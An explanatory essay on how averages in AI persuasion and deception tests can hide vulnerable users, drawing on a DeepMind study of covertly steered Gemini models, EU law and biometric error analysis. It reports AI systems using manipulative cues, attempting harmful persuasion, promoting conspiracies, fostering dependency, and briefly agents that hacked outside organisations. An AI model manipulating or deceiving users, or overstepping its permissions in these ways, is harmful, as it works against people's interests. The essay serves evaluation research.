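# How average scores in tests of AI persuasion and deception can hide the most vulnerable users

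## How persuasion and deception tests produce an average

AI persuasion tests measure whether talking to an AI system changes what people believe or do. Most test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers run them before releasing a model, and governments and academics run them to find out how strong the influence is and how it works. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run dozens of studies of AI influence with over 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

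Tests of AI persuasion and deception usually report an average over all participants. An AI system that influences everyone slightly can produce the same average as one that strongly influences a few people and has no effect on the rest. Engineers who build fingerprint and voice recognition faced a similar problem in the 1990s and developed tests to find the users most affected by a system's errors. How much the problem matters for AI persuasion is debatable. If persuasion moves most people by similar amounts, as some researchers hold, the average hides little.

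### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning, for instance by exaggerating a danger to frighten them. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) instead reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and so treats manipulation as something different in kind.

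Tests of AI persuasion and deception measure two things, efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is how much an AI system changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control condition, and measuring it requires human participants. Propensity is how often the system uses manipulative or deceptive tactics, whether or not they work. Many deception tests measure only propensity. Benchmarks such as DeceptionBench and OpenDeception, for example, score a model's behaviour in set scenarios or simulated conversations, without human participants.

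A high efficacy score doesn't by itself mean that anyone was harmed. Someone persuaded by a sound argument counts the same as someone persuaded by misplaced guilt, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy." The score doesn't measure whether a change goes against the person's interests, which is what would make them vulnerable and not just persuadable.

### Random assignment and the average effect

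Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot makes people more favourable to high-speed rail. They use random assignment, letting chance decide which participants talk to the chatbot and which form a control group that doesn't. If they only surveyed the chatbot's users, they couldn't tell whether it had changed anyone's mind, since people who choose to discuss railways with a chatbot may have liked railways already. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups roughly similar in age, education, stubbornness and everything else. Any later difference between the groups then comes from either the chatbot or chance, and statisticians call the difference significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

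The average effect is the mean outcome of the group that talked to the chatbot minus the mean outcome of the control group. If the chatbot group ends at 57 on a 0 to 100 scale of support and the control group ends at 52, the average effect is 5 points. The effect on any one person could be larger or smaller than that. Each participant is in only one group, so researchers never see how that person would have scored in the other.

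Most headline findings in this field are averages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes an AISI study from June 2026 in which AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, across nearly 20,000 conversations on policy issues. Tadepalli doubts that such laboratory results carry over to the outside world. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the average results of seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found no significant difference between language models and human persuaders, with a gap of 0.02 standard deviations. They also report substantial heterogeneity, but this measures how much results varied between studies, not how much people within a study differed.

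### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

The study by Akbulut and colleagues, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, helps show how such averages arise because its appendices give the underlying counts. The researchers recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). They ran nine studies, one for each combination of country and domain (public policy, finance and health).

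Every participant began by giving a position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies this was support for a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies it was the division of a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the US) between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies a preference between two fictitious supplements. Chance then put each participant into one of three conditions of about equal size:

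- Under explicit steering, the participant chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. The model had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- Under non-explicit steering, the model had the covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- In the control condition, the participant turned over flip cards and met no AI at all.

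The flip cards were also one-sided, so the study compares a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading. The size of its effects depends on how convincing the cards were.

Participants then gave their position again and faced two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. One was whether to make a commitment in principle, by signing a petition or agreeing to consult a financial or health adviser. The other was whether to donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra bonus on their chosen investment strategy, or give up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that they had invented the campaign groups and products.

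The researchers summarised each participant's change in belief as a yes or a no. A participant who started on the side that the AI or the cards promoted counted as "strengthened" after moving at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. A participant who started on the opposite side counted as "flipped" after crossing the midpoint.

They then compared the groups with an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 316 participants under explicit steering strengthened their belief and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. In the flip-card group, 99 did and 489 did not, for odds of 0.20. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds were the same with the AI as with the cards.

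It's easy to misread 4.76 as "nearly five times as likely". The shares were 49% and 17%, so participants who talked to the steered model were about 2.9 times as likely to strengthen their belief. The full set of odds ratios looks like this, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval (the margin of error around the estimate) excludes 1:

| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
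|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Explicit | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Flipped belief | Explicit | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | Explicit | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

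Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was highly effective in finance, less so in public policy and least in health, where the model without explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Part of this pattern comes from differences between the cards. Under explicit steering, the share of participants with a strengthened belief was lowest in finance (49%, against 56% in policy and 59% in health). Finance still has the largest odds ratio on that measure because its cards strengthened the belief of only 17% of readers, compared with 58% for the health cards. The researchers acknowledge that differences between the baselines could explain some of the gap between domains.

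To measure propensity, the researchers used a second language model as a judge to search the policy conversations for eight cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These rates are somewhat uncertain, because the judge agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with lay raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Explicit steering produced more than three times as many responses with cues, but outcomes differed little. Across all three domains, three of the twelve direct comparisons between the two kinds of steering were significant.

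### What the pooled ratios leave unknown

The study breaks its results down only by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. UK and US participants resembled each other more, with no significant difference in 7 of 12 comparisons in the appendix (the main text gives 9 of 14). In the health and policy studies, participants in India were more willing to commit themselves, with money or in principle, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

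This is decent evidence that one country's results don't transfer to another. It is weaker evidence that AI influence differs by country, because the comparisons pool all three conditions, including the flip cards. The test would also show a difference between countries if Indian participants sign more petitions whatever they have just read or heard. A figure for India is still an average over 2,762 people.

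The researchers also collected information that could show who responded most. After the task, participants filled in scales of AI literacy and attitudes to AI. Those in the finance studies also answered questions on risk-taking and three standard financial literacy questions (on interest, inflation and diversification), and those in the health studies rated how much attention they pay to their health. The appendices list every item but don't break down the outcomes by any of these traits, so a reader can't tell whether the 316 finance participants who strengthened their belief were spread evenly over the sample or were mostly people who couldn't answer the inflation question. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of techniques that exploit vulnerable populations to future work.

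Pooling also hides how far each participant moved and how many people the AI made a difference to. A move from 49 to 51 on a policy counts as a flip, and so does a move from 10 to 95, but a move from 10 to 45 does not. With 49% strengthened by the steered model and 17% by the cards, the AI could have made the difference for anywhere from 32% to 49% of people. The simplest reading is 32%, which assumes that everyone who would have responded to the cards would also have responded to the AI. The figure would be 49% if none of them would have.

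These ratios inform decisions about releasing models. Google DeepMind checks each new frontier model against a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, roughly the ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially where the stakes are high. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier test with 610 participants in the UK and says the company judges whether a model is near that level mainly by efficacy. In that test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor but showed no significant gain in efficacy, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the level. Three months later, the company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported only a single figure for efficacy, a maximum odds ratio of 3.6.

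Without the baseline, that figure doesn't even show the size of the average effect. If 1% of the control group changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 means that about 3.5% of the AI group did, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. If half of the control group changed their minds, the same ratio means that about 78% of the AI group did, a difference of 28 points. Google DeepMind has continued to test for this risk, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on it.

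### Two systems with the same average

A made-up example shows the problem. Two AI systems each talk to 1,000 people, whose beliefs are measured on a scale from 0 to 100. System A moves everyone by 2 points, while System B moves 4% of people by 50 points and the rest not at all.

System A moves 1,000 people by 2 points each, for a total of 2,000 points. System B moves 40 people by 50 points each, which also totals 2,000. Dividing each total by 1,000 people gives an average effect of 2 points for both systems.

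The two systems affect people very differently. If the scale is the share of $1,000 that a person puts into a risky fund, system A shifts $20 of each person's money, which few would notice. System B shifts $500 for each of 40 people and doesn't affect the other 960. A safety team that sees only the average would treat the systems alike, and would probably find 2 points reassuring. More participants wouldn't help, because a larger experiment would only estimate the same 2 points more precisely.

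Yes-or-no outcomes like the ones in the DeepMind study do differ between A and B, but the difference depends on where people start. Suppose all 1,000 people start at 40 and the system pushes them upwards. System A moves everyone to 42 and flips nobody, while system B moves 40 people to 90, flipping all 40. If everyone starts at 49 instead, system A flips all 1,000 people by moving them to 51, and system B still flips 40. A low flip rate can therefore hide large changes in a few people, even though trivial changes alone can produce a high one.

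Real systems presumably fall somewhere between A and B, and there is at least one experiment in which similar averages came with different spreads. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for it or against it. The models could raise average belief substantially and could also lower it substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Yet arguing against the conspiracy produced more large changes in belief. The averages alone would have missed that. (A large measured change is not quite the same thing as a large effect on that person, since people's answers also drift for reasons unrelated to the conversation.)

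Propensity scores have the same weakness. Suppose each of the two systems again holds 1,000 conversations, with 25 responses in each. System A uses one manipulative cue in every conversation. System B uses a cue in all 25 responses of 40 conversations and none in the other 960. Both systems have a cue in 1,000 of their 25,000 responses, a propensity of 4%. Calculating a rate for each conversation and averaging those rates also gives 4%. Neither calculation shows that 40 users of system B met manipulation in every response, while each user of system A met only one cue, such as an appeal to guilt, in a long conversation.

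The DeepMind figures of 30.3% and 8.8% are rates of this kind, calculated over all responses in a condition. The attempt rate, a propensity measure used by the research group FAR.AI, is another. It is the share of test cases in which a model tries to persuade someone of something harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, the most cautious model tested made the attempt in roughly a quarter of cases on unambiguously harmful topics. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic have since come close to zero. A rate of one quarter could mean a moderate risk for every user or a near-certain attempt for users with certain interests.

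Alongside their human studies, Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations between Gemini 3 Pro and simulated users with either high or low expertise and either high or low resistance to advice. One of the four personas knows little about the subject and tends to accept the assistant's suggestions. Pooled over all four personas, the published cue rates are 64.5% under explicit steering, 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 1.9% when the model had no persuasive goal. These conversations could have shown whether the model manipulated the trusting novice more than the sceptical expert, but the results don't include that comparison.

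## What makes a user vulnerable

It seems natural to call the 40 people whom system B moved "vulnerable", but the word has several meanings. Other fields have the same trouble with it. Gilodi, Albert and Nienaber (2022), in *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration*, point out that some researchers treat the term as self-explanatory although the field has no common understanding of it. For AI persuasion, four things need separating:

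- Susceptibility is how far a given kind of influence moves a person, in any direction.
- Direction is whether the influence moves them towards their own interests or against them.
- Exposure is how often and how long they use the system.
- Severity is what a given change costs them.

Here, a vulnerable user is one who is easily influenced against their own interests. Vulnerability therefore depends on both how susceptible the user is and the direction in which they are moved. The harm also depends on how much the user is exposed to such influence and how severe the consequences are.

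Persuasion experiments mostly measure susceptibility. In the Google DeepMind study, each participant who talked to the AI had only one conversation with it, so exposure varied far less than in ordinary use. Akbulut and colleagues kept severity low because they considered it indefensible to inflict real harm on participants. Their efficacy score also doesn't account for direction.

### Hard cases

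Imagine someone who moves 10 points after hearing a good argument and 10 points after hearing a bad one. A second person moves 10 points for the good argument and only 2 for the bad one. An experiment that used only good arguments would score them the same, though only one of them is easy to mislead. Making that person more stubborn would protect them from bad advice, but they would also ignore a chatbot that corrected a dangerous mistake. (People who trust AI may be somewhat like this, since there is evidence that they move further in both directions.)

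Direction is also the hardest of the four to measure, because someone has to decide what a person's interests are. In the finance studies, moving money from the safe fund to the risky one could be sensible for a 25-year-old saving for retirement and reckless for someone who needs the money next month, but both would count as the same number of points.

A person who is hard to persuade can be at greater risk than one who is easy to persuade, if they use the system much more. Suppose a chatbot recommends a bad investment. It has a 5% chance per conversation of convincing one user, who talks to it once a month, and a 0.1% chance of convincing another, who talks to it five times a day. Over a year, the chance that it convinces the first user at least once is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. For the second user, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁸²⁵, or about 84%.

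That calculation treats every conversation as an independent attempt, which is doubtful. Someone who has turned down the same advice 500 times may be immune to it. But conversations can also build on one another. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion app that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but over weeks or months the child may come to rely on the app at the expense of other people. An experiment with one conversation per participant can't detect this gradual change.

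Some states that make a user vulnerable are temporary. Grief can leave a normally careful person open to a sales pitch for a few months. A person in a manic episode sleeps little, may talk to a chatbot all night, and can spend their savings in days. They may welcome encouragement for a grand plan but reject any advice to slow down, so no single susceptibility score would describe them.

A single experiment also can't show whether system B's 40 people are permanently easy to move or were only temporarily so, perhaps because they were having a terrible month. In the first case, the other 960 are safe from system B. In the second, the same experiment a year later would find a different 40, and many of the 960 would eventually become vulnerable.

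Finally, suppose a chatbot talks a wealthy person and a poor person into the same bad purchase, and each loses $500. A persuasion test would record no difference between them, because they were equally susceptible. But the poor person may now be unable to pay the rent. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, losing $500 lowers wellbeing about 69 times as much for someone who has $1,000 as for someone who has $50,000.

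### Person, situation or pairing

These cases suggest that vulnerability could depend on a person's situation, such as bereavement or debt, or on the combination of a particular person and a particular system. It is difficult to see vulnerability as a fixed trait, because grief passes and the heavy user's risk comes from a habit.

The bioethicist Florencia Luna's account of vulnerability, in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (2019), fits the pairing view well. It grew out of medical research ethics, where guidelines tended to label whole populations as vulnerable. Luna objects that such a label covers everyone in the group whatever their circumstances, and proposes thinking of vulnerability as layers that a person can acquire and lose. Each layer is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, and does no damage until something triggers it. One layer can also trigger others,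 which Luna calls a cascade.

A recently widowed man's grief may make no difference while he uses a chatbot to plan meals, but it could make him vulnerable to a companion app that tells him nobody else understands him. If he then sees less of his friends, he becomes isolated as well as bereaved, and the app's influence grows. Akbulut and colleagues similarly describe manipulation as "dyadic" because an attempt succeeds only if a particular human changes their mind. This is one reason they think benchmarks without human participants are insufficient.

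One objection is that everyone has some layer that some system could trigger, so the word "vulnerable" no longer helps a regulator or a safety team decide whom to protect. Luna responds by ranking the layers, giving priority to those most likely to be triggered and most damaging. That seems reasonable, but it requires knowing the triggers, and nobody knows all of them in advance for a new AI system.

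Researchers would need to test the same people with several AI systems to help establish how much vulnerability depends on the pairing of user and system. If the same people are easy to influence whatever the system, vulnerability is close to a personal trait, and researchers could learn a lot by identifying those people once. But if different systems influence different people, researchers can learn little about who is at risk from one model by testing another.

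### The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer

A version of this problem has existed in EU consumer law for two decades. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a commercial practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a choice about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made.

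The average consumer here is a notional person who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The preamble states that the test "is not a statistical test", so courts use their own judgement about how a typical consumer would react and don't have to calculate a mean. But just as a mean can hide severe harm to a few people, a practice that ruins a few people without affecting the typical consumer is hard to challenge under this standard.

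The directive makes up for this by changing the comparison group in two situations. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, such as children, courts consider the average member of that group. They do the same if the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. Ondrejova (2025) defends this second standard as a necessary complement to the first, which protects consumers while leaving room for legitimate business.

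The group standard can miss much of system B's effect. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 users are over 75, and that 16 of the 40 people whom the system moves are in that group. The system then moves 8% of the over-75s, compared with 3% of everyone else (24 out of 800). But it has no effect on the other 184 people over 75, so the average member of the group may seem fine too. On a strict reading, the group standard might not apply at all, because the system also distorts the behaviour of 24 younger people.

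Credulity means almost the same as susceptibility, so it could in principle cover all 40. But credulous people must also form a clearly identifiable group to qualify, and a trader usually can't tell who they are.

One provision does look at individual circumstances. When courts decide whether a trader used harassment, coercion or undue influence, they consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A bereavement could qualify, but it's less clear whether a company "knows" about one that a user mentioned only to its chatbot.

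On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), that would repeal the directive. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would keep the directive's substance and add nearly twenty specific obligations on digital practices. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well from AI agents and personalised prices.

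### Article 5 of the AI Act

The directive covers only commercial dealings, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that talked someone into a conspiracy theory or into harming themselves. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in application since February 2025, covers any kind of behaviour. Two of its prohibitions matter here:

- Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques which appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
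- Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that take advantage of weaknesses people have "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It doesn't require any impairment of informed decision-making, since it assumes that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

Both rules apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or has that as its objective, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion doesn't have to be intentional. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

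The Act doesn't define significant harm. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list several factors: the harm's severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Bruises and temporary discomfort fall below the threshold, while encouraging self-harm is above it. The guidelines set no threshold in money for financial harm, but under them a harm that is minor for most people may be significant for a vulnerable group. A $500 loss could therefore be significant for someone in extreme poverty but not for someone wealthy.

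The guidelines also state that the effects on individuals should be material and significant in every case. System A, which shifts $20 of each person's money, would almost certainly fall short of this threshold however many people used it, but System B might meet it. The legal threshold depends on the size of individual effects, which an average doesn't reveal.

The Commission reads "due to" in Article 5(1)(b) to mean that a person's susceptibility must result from belonging to one of the listed groups. This covers children, older people, people with disabilities, people in extreme poverty, and ethnic or religious minorities, and potentially migrants and people who are temporarily unemployed or deeply in debt. It doesn't cover loneliness, because anyone can experience it, and presumably doesn't cover grief for the same reason. The guidelines define disability as a long-term impairment, so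 someone with a long-standing diagnosis of bipolar disorder could probably count as disabled during a manic episode, but it's less clear that a person in their first episode would.

Article 5(1)(a) may instead protect some of these people if a system uses a manipulative technique that plays on their weakness. As in consumer law, authorities start from the average individual in the system's target group. But the European Commission allows them to consider specific individuals where assessing the average is difficult or ineffective, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised. It gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that pushes certain users into dangerous exercise. If the provider failed to take suitable precautions, it is enough that the chatbot can distort those users' behaviour in a seriously harmful way.

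This is the closest EU law comes to addressing individual susceptibility, but it applies only when the system uses a prohibited technique. Providers also aren't responsible for harm from events in a user's life that they could not foresee. The Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high.

Authorities have had little time to apply any of this, since the Commission and national authorities only began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Responsibility for Article 5 lies mainly with national market surveillance authorities. Member states had to designate these by August 2025, but the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found that the official list still had contact points for only 8 of the 27 countries in March 2026. An initial list of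 the authorities has about 2,000 entries, according to CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, so their interpretations could easily diverge. The Act's first enforcement test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organisations, rather than manipulation, as described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

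### People outside the protected groups

The newest proposal also defines whom it protects by group. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would require chatbots accessible to minors to avoid features "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, these chatbots could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. Roeingh welcomes the attention to how harm builds up over time, but notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A rule for minors would not protect a lonely 40-year-old who uses the same app for as many hours.

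Group rules are practical because a company can find out whether children use its product much more easily than it can find out who is lonely. A rule that companies can follow may protect more people than a subtler rule they can't follow. Vulnerability can also differ substantially between groups. In the example above, system B was more than twice as likely to move users over 75 as other users.

Even so, a rule that protected only the over-75s would miss 24 of those 40 people, and it would treat as vulnerable 184 people whom the system didn't move at all. Most cases can fall outside a higher-risk group when that group is a small part of the population, because a lower rate among many more people can still produce more cases.

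How bad this is depends on how much harm each person suffers. Suppose the older users live on fixed incomes, so the same loss does each of them three times as much harm as it does a younger user. If each younger user suffers one unit of harm, the 16 older users suffer 48 units in total and the 24 younger ones suffer 24. A rule for the over-75s would then cover only 40% of the people system B moved but two-thirds of the harm.

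## How biometrics finds the users a system fails

Before a law can protect groups, someone has to choose them. Because the same person uses a recognition system many times, biometric engineers could instead record each person's attempts and look for people for whom the system repeatedly made errors, whatever their age or circumstances.

Biometrics researchers were slow to make a habit of looking for the users a system fails. In *Biometric System and Data Analysis*, Dunstone and Yager (2009) write that four decades of research concentrated on lowering systems' overall error rates. They think this reliance on collective statistics is one reason algorithms that do extremely well in the laboratory can fall short in real use.

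### Match scores and thresholds

The early work on individual differences was on speaker verification, which means checking from a person's voice whether they are who they claim to be. Suppose a woman phones a bank and says she is Ada. The system compares her speech with a stored model of Ada's voice and scores the match. It accepts her as Ada if the score is above a fixed threshold and rejects her otherwise.

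The system can make two kinds of error. A miss is the rejection of the true speaker, and a false alarm is the acceptance of an impostor. (Researchers who work on other biometrics usually call these false rejects and false accepts.) The table gives made-up scores for four women, each of whom claims to be each of the four in turn:

| Speaker | Claims to be Ada | Claims to be Bea | Claims to be Cleo | Claims to be Dora |
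|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80 | 12 | 47 | 15 |
| Bea | 10 | 45 | 52 | 11 |
| Cleo | 14 | 18 | 84 | 9 |
| Dora | 38 | 41 | 63 | 78 |

With a threshold of 50, the system wrongly rejects Bea when she gives her own name, and it wrongly accepts both Bea and Dora as Cleo. That is one miss in four genuine attempts (25%) and two false alarms in twelve impostor attempts (17%). The rates don't show that the only miss is Bea's or that both false alarms involve Cleo's account.

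Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. At 44 the system would accept Bea, but it would also accept Ada as Cleo. At 64 it would stop every impostor but still reject Bea. Engineers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, which is also an average over everyone. It is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common.

### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

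Speech researchers had long joked that speakers divided into sheep, for whom a system works well, and goats, for whom it doesn't. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, in *SHEEP, GOATS, LAMBS and WOLVES* (1998), turned the joke into testable hypotheses. They did so because, in data from the previous year's evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), picking a different random set of speakers could change the false alarm rate by a factor of 9 at the same miss rate.

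They define four types of speaker:

- Sheep are ordinary speakers. They make up most of the population, and systems work normally for them.
- Goats are hard to recognise and account for a disproportionate share of misses.
- Lambs are easy to imitate, in the sense that a randomly chosen speaker is unusually likely to pass as one of them.
- Wolves are unusually likely to pass as other people.

In the made-up table, Bea is a goat, Cleo is a lamb and Dora is the closest to a wolf. In the 1998 data, an "impostor" attempt matched one person's ordinary speech against another person's model. Nobody was faking a voice, even though the animal names suggest cunning.

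Doddington and colleagues write each score as S(i, j, k). Here j is the person speaking, i numbers the segments of speech from that person, and k is the person whose identity the system is checking. In the table, j is the row and k is the column. Over many segments, the scores for a given pair have a distribution, f(· | j, k). For each animal there is a null hypothesis, the assumption that no such animal exists:

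- Without goats, f(· | k, k) is the same for every k. Testing this means comparing the cells on the table's diagonal, where people claim their own identity.
- Without lambs, f(· | j, k) doesn't depend on k as long as j and k are different people. Testing this means comparing columns, leaving out the diagonal.
- Without wolves, f(· | j, k) doesn't depend on j as long as j and k are different people. Testing this means comparing rows, again without the diagonal.

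The researchers used three standard tests, including the F-test and the Kruskal-Wallis test. The F-test compares how much people's average scores vary with how much each person's own scores vary. Even if everyone were alike, the averages would differ a little by chance, and a large F means they differ by more than that. The F-test assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The Kruskal-Wallis test avoids this assumption by replacing all the scores with their ranks, from lowest to highest, and checking whether some people have more high or low ranks than chance would explain.

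Lambs and wolves are harder to test for because each impostor score involves two people. Cleo's column might look high only because a wolf tried her account. The Durbin test deals with this by ranking scores separately within each row. In Ada's row, leaving out her own model, Bea's model ranks 1, Dora's 2 and Cleo's 3. Ranking every row this way and adding each model's ranks gives totals of 4 for Ada's model, 5 for Dora's, 6 for Bea's and 9 for Cleo's. Without lambs, each model's expected total would be 6. Cleo's 9 is the highest possible. Dora's high scores against everyone don't distort the totals, because the ranking compares her scores only with one another. To look for wolves, the researchers ranked speakers within each column instead.

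### What the 1998 tests found

The data came from NIST's 1998 evaluation, which covered 500 speakers and 12 recognition systems. Doddington and colleagues tried to remove differences caused by the telephone rather than the speaker. They kept only women, 30-second test segments, one type of microphone, and calls from a different number than the one in the training recordings. This left 535 matching trials, in which the speaker was who she was claimed to be, from 154 women.

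The official evaluation compared each segment with only 10 models, which is too few to find lambs and wolves. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore ran its system again on every combination of segment and model, producing 399,462 non-matching trials. The main results come from that one system, although the researchers expected them to hold more widely because most of the other sites used similar technology.

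The researchers rejected all three null hypotheses at the 0.01 level, which means chance alone would produce differences this large less than once in a hundred times. For goats, they relied on the F-test and a Kruskal-Wallis test of the 39 women who had at least five test segments. For wolves, they reported the Durbin test. For lambs, all three tests were significant.

With nearly 400,000 trials, though, even small differences between speakers would be statistically significant. In a plot of the highest impostor score for each model, one model stood out and the rest showed no separate group of lambs. The evidence for goats comes from far fewer trials, so the differences between speakers are probably larger in that case.

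A woman's rank as a lamb correlated only mildly with her rank as a wolf (about 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match). Her rank as a goat showed no apparent correlation with either, so someone who is hard to recognise (a goat) isn't necessarily easy to impersonate (a lamb).

In the best-known result, the 25% of speakers who were most goat-like accounted for 75% of the misses. Doddington and colleagues had set the threshold so that the system missed 1% of true speakers and accepted 10% of impostors.

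That figure rests on very few errors. A 1% miss rate on all 535 matching trials is about five misses. The ranking covered only the 39 women with at least five segments. They contributed at most 420 of the trials, since each of the other 115 women contributed at least one. If the 1% rate applied to them too, they had about four misses. If three of the four fell on the ten most goat-like women, the share is 75%, and one miss more or fewer in that group would have made it 100% or 50%.

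The method also tends to produce a high figure, because the researchers seem to have ranked the women on the same scores in which they counted the misses. Each miss is a low score, so it moves the woman who made it towards the goat end of the ranking. If the ranking used misses alone, the top ten would account for all four misses even if every woman had the same chance of a miss, because four misses can involve at most four women. A fairer check would rank the women on half of their segments and count misses in the other half.

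The 75% figure is based on only the handful of genuine scores below the threshold, so it is poor evidence of how concentrated the errors were. The evidence for goats doesn't depend on it, because the F-test and the Kruskal-Wallis test use all the genuine scores. Small samples have remained a problem in the field. Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues (2022) list too few users and too few recording sessions in *FETA* among the common pitfalls in evaluating systems that recognise people by how they touch a screen.

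Rejecting the hypothesis that everyone is alike doesn't prove that there are distinct classes of people, and Doddington and colleagues thought distinct classes "quite unlikely". They expected a continuum, on which people are more or less goatish, lambish or wolfish. They also allowed that some of the differences might not come from the speakers, for instance if certain people tended to use certain phones.

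### Doves, worms, chameleons and phantoms

A goat gets low scores against her own model, but this alone doesn't say what has gone wrong. Her voice may match nothing well, including other people's models, or the system may confuse her with others. Yager and Dunstone (2010) added four categories that take both kinds of score into account:

| | Low impostor scores | High impostor scores |
|---|---|---|
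| High genuine scores | Dove | Chameleon |
| Low genuine scores | Phantom | Worm |

Doves are the best users for a system. Worms are the worst, because the system often fails to recognise them and also tends to mistake other people for them. The system tends to find a strong match when it compares a chameleon's sample with anyone's, including their own, and a weak match when it does the same for a phantom.

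Alexander, Forth and colleagues explain how to find these users in *Zooplots for Speaker Recognition with Tall and Fat Animals*. For each person, the analyst calculates the average score of their own attempts and the average score of other people's attempts to match them, then plots the two averages as a point on a chart. Anyone in the top or bottom quarter on both averages gets the label for that corner of the chart. In the made-up table, Cleo has the highest genuine score (84) and the highest average impostor score (54). With only four people, the top quarter is one person, so Cleo is a chameleon as well as a lamb.

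These cut-offs always put some users in the top quarter, however alike the users are. Even if the two averages were unrelated, each corner would contain about one user in 16 (a quarter of a quarter), so an analyst should expect to find a few worms by chance. The analyst has to show that a corner holds clearly more or fewer users than that, which is why Yager and Dunstone's formal definitions include a statistical test.

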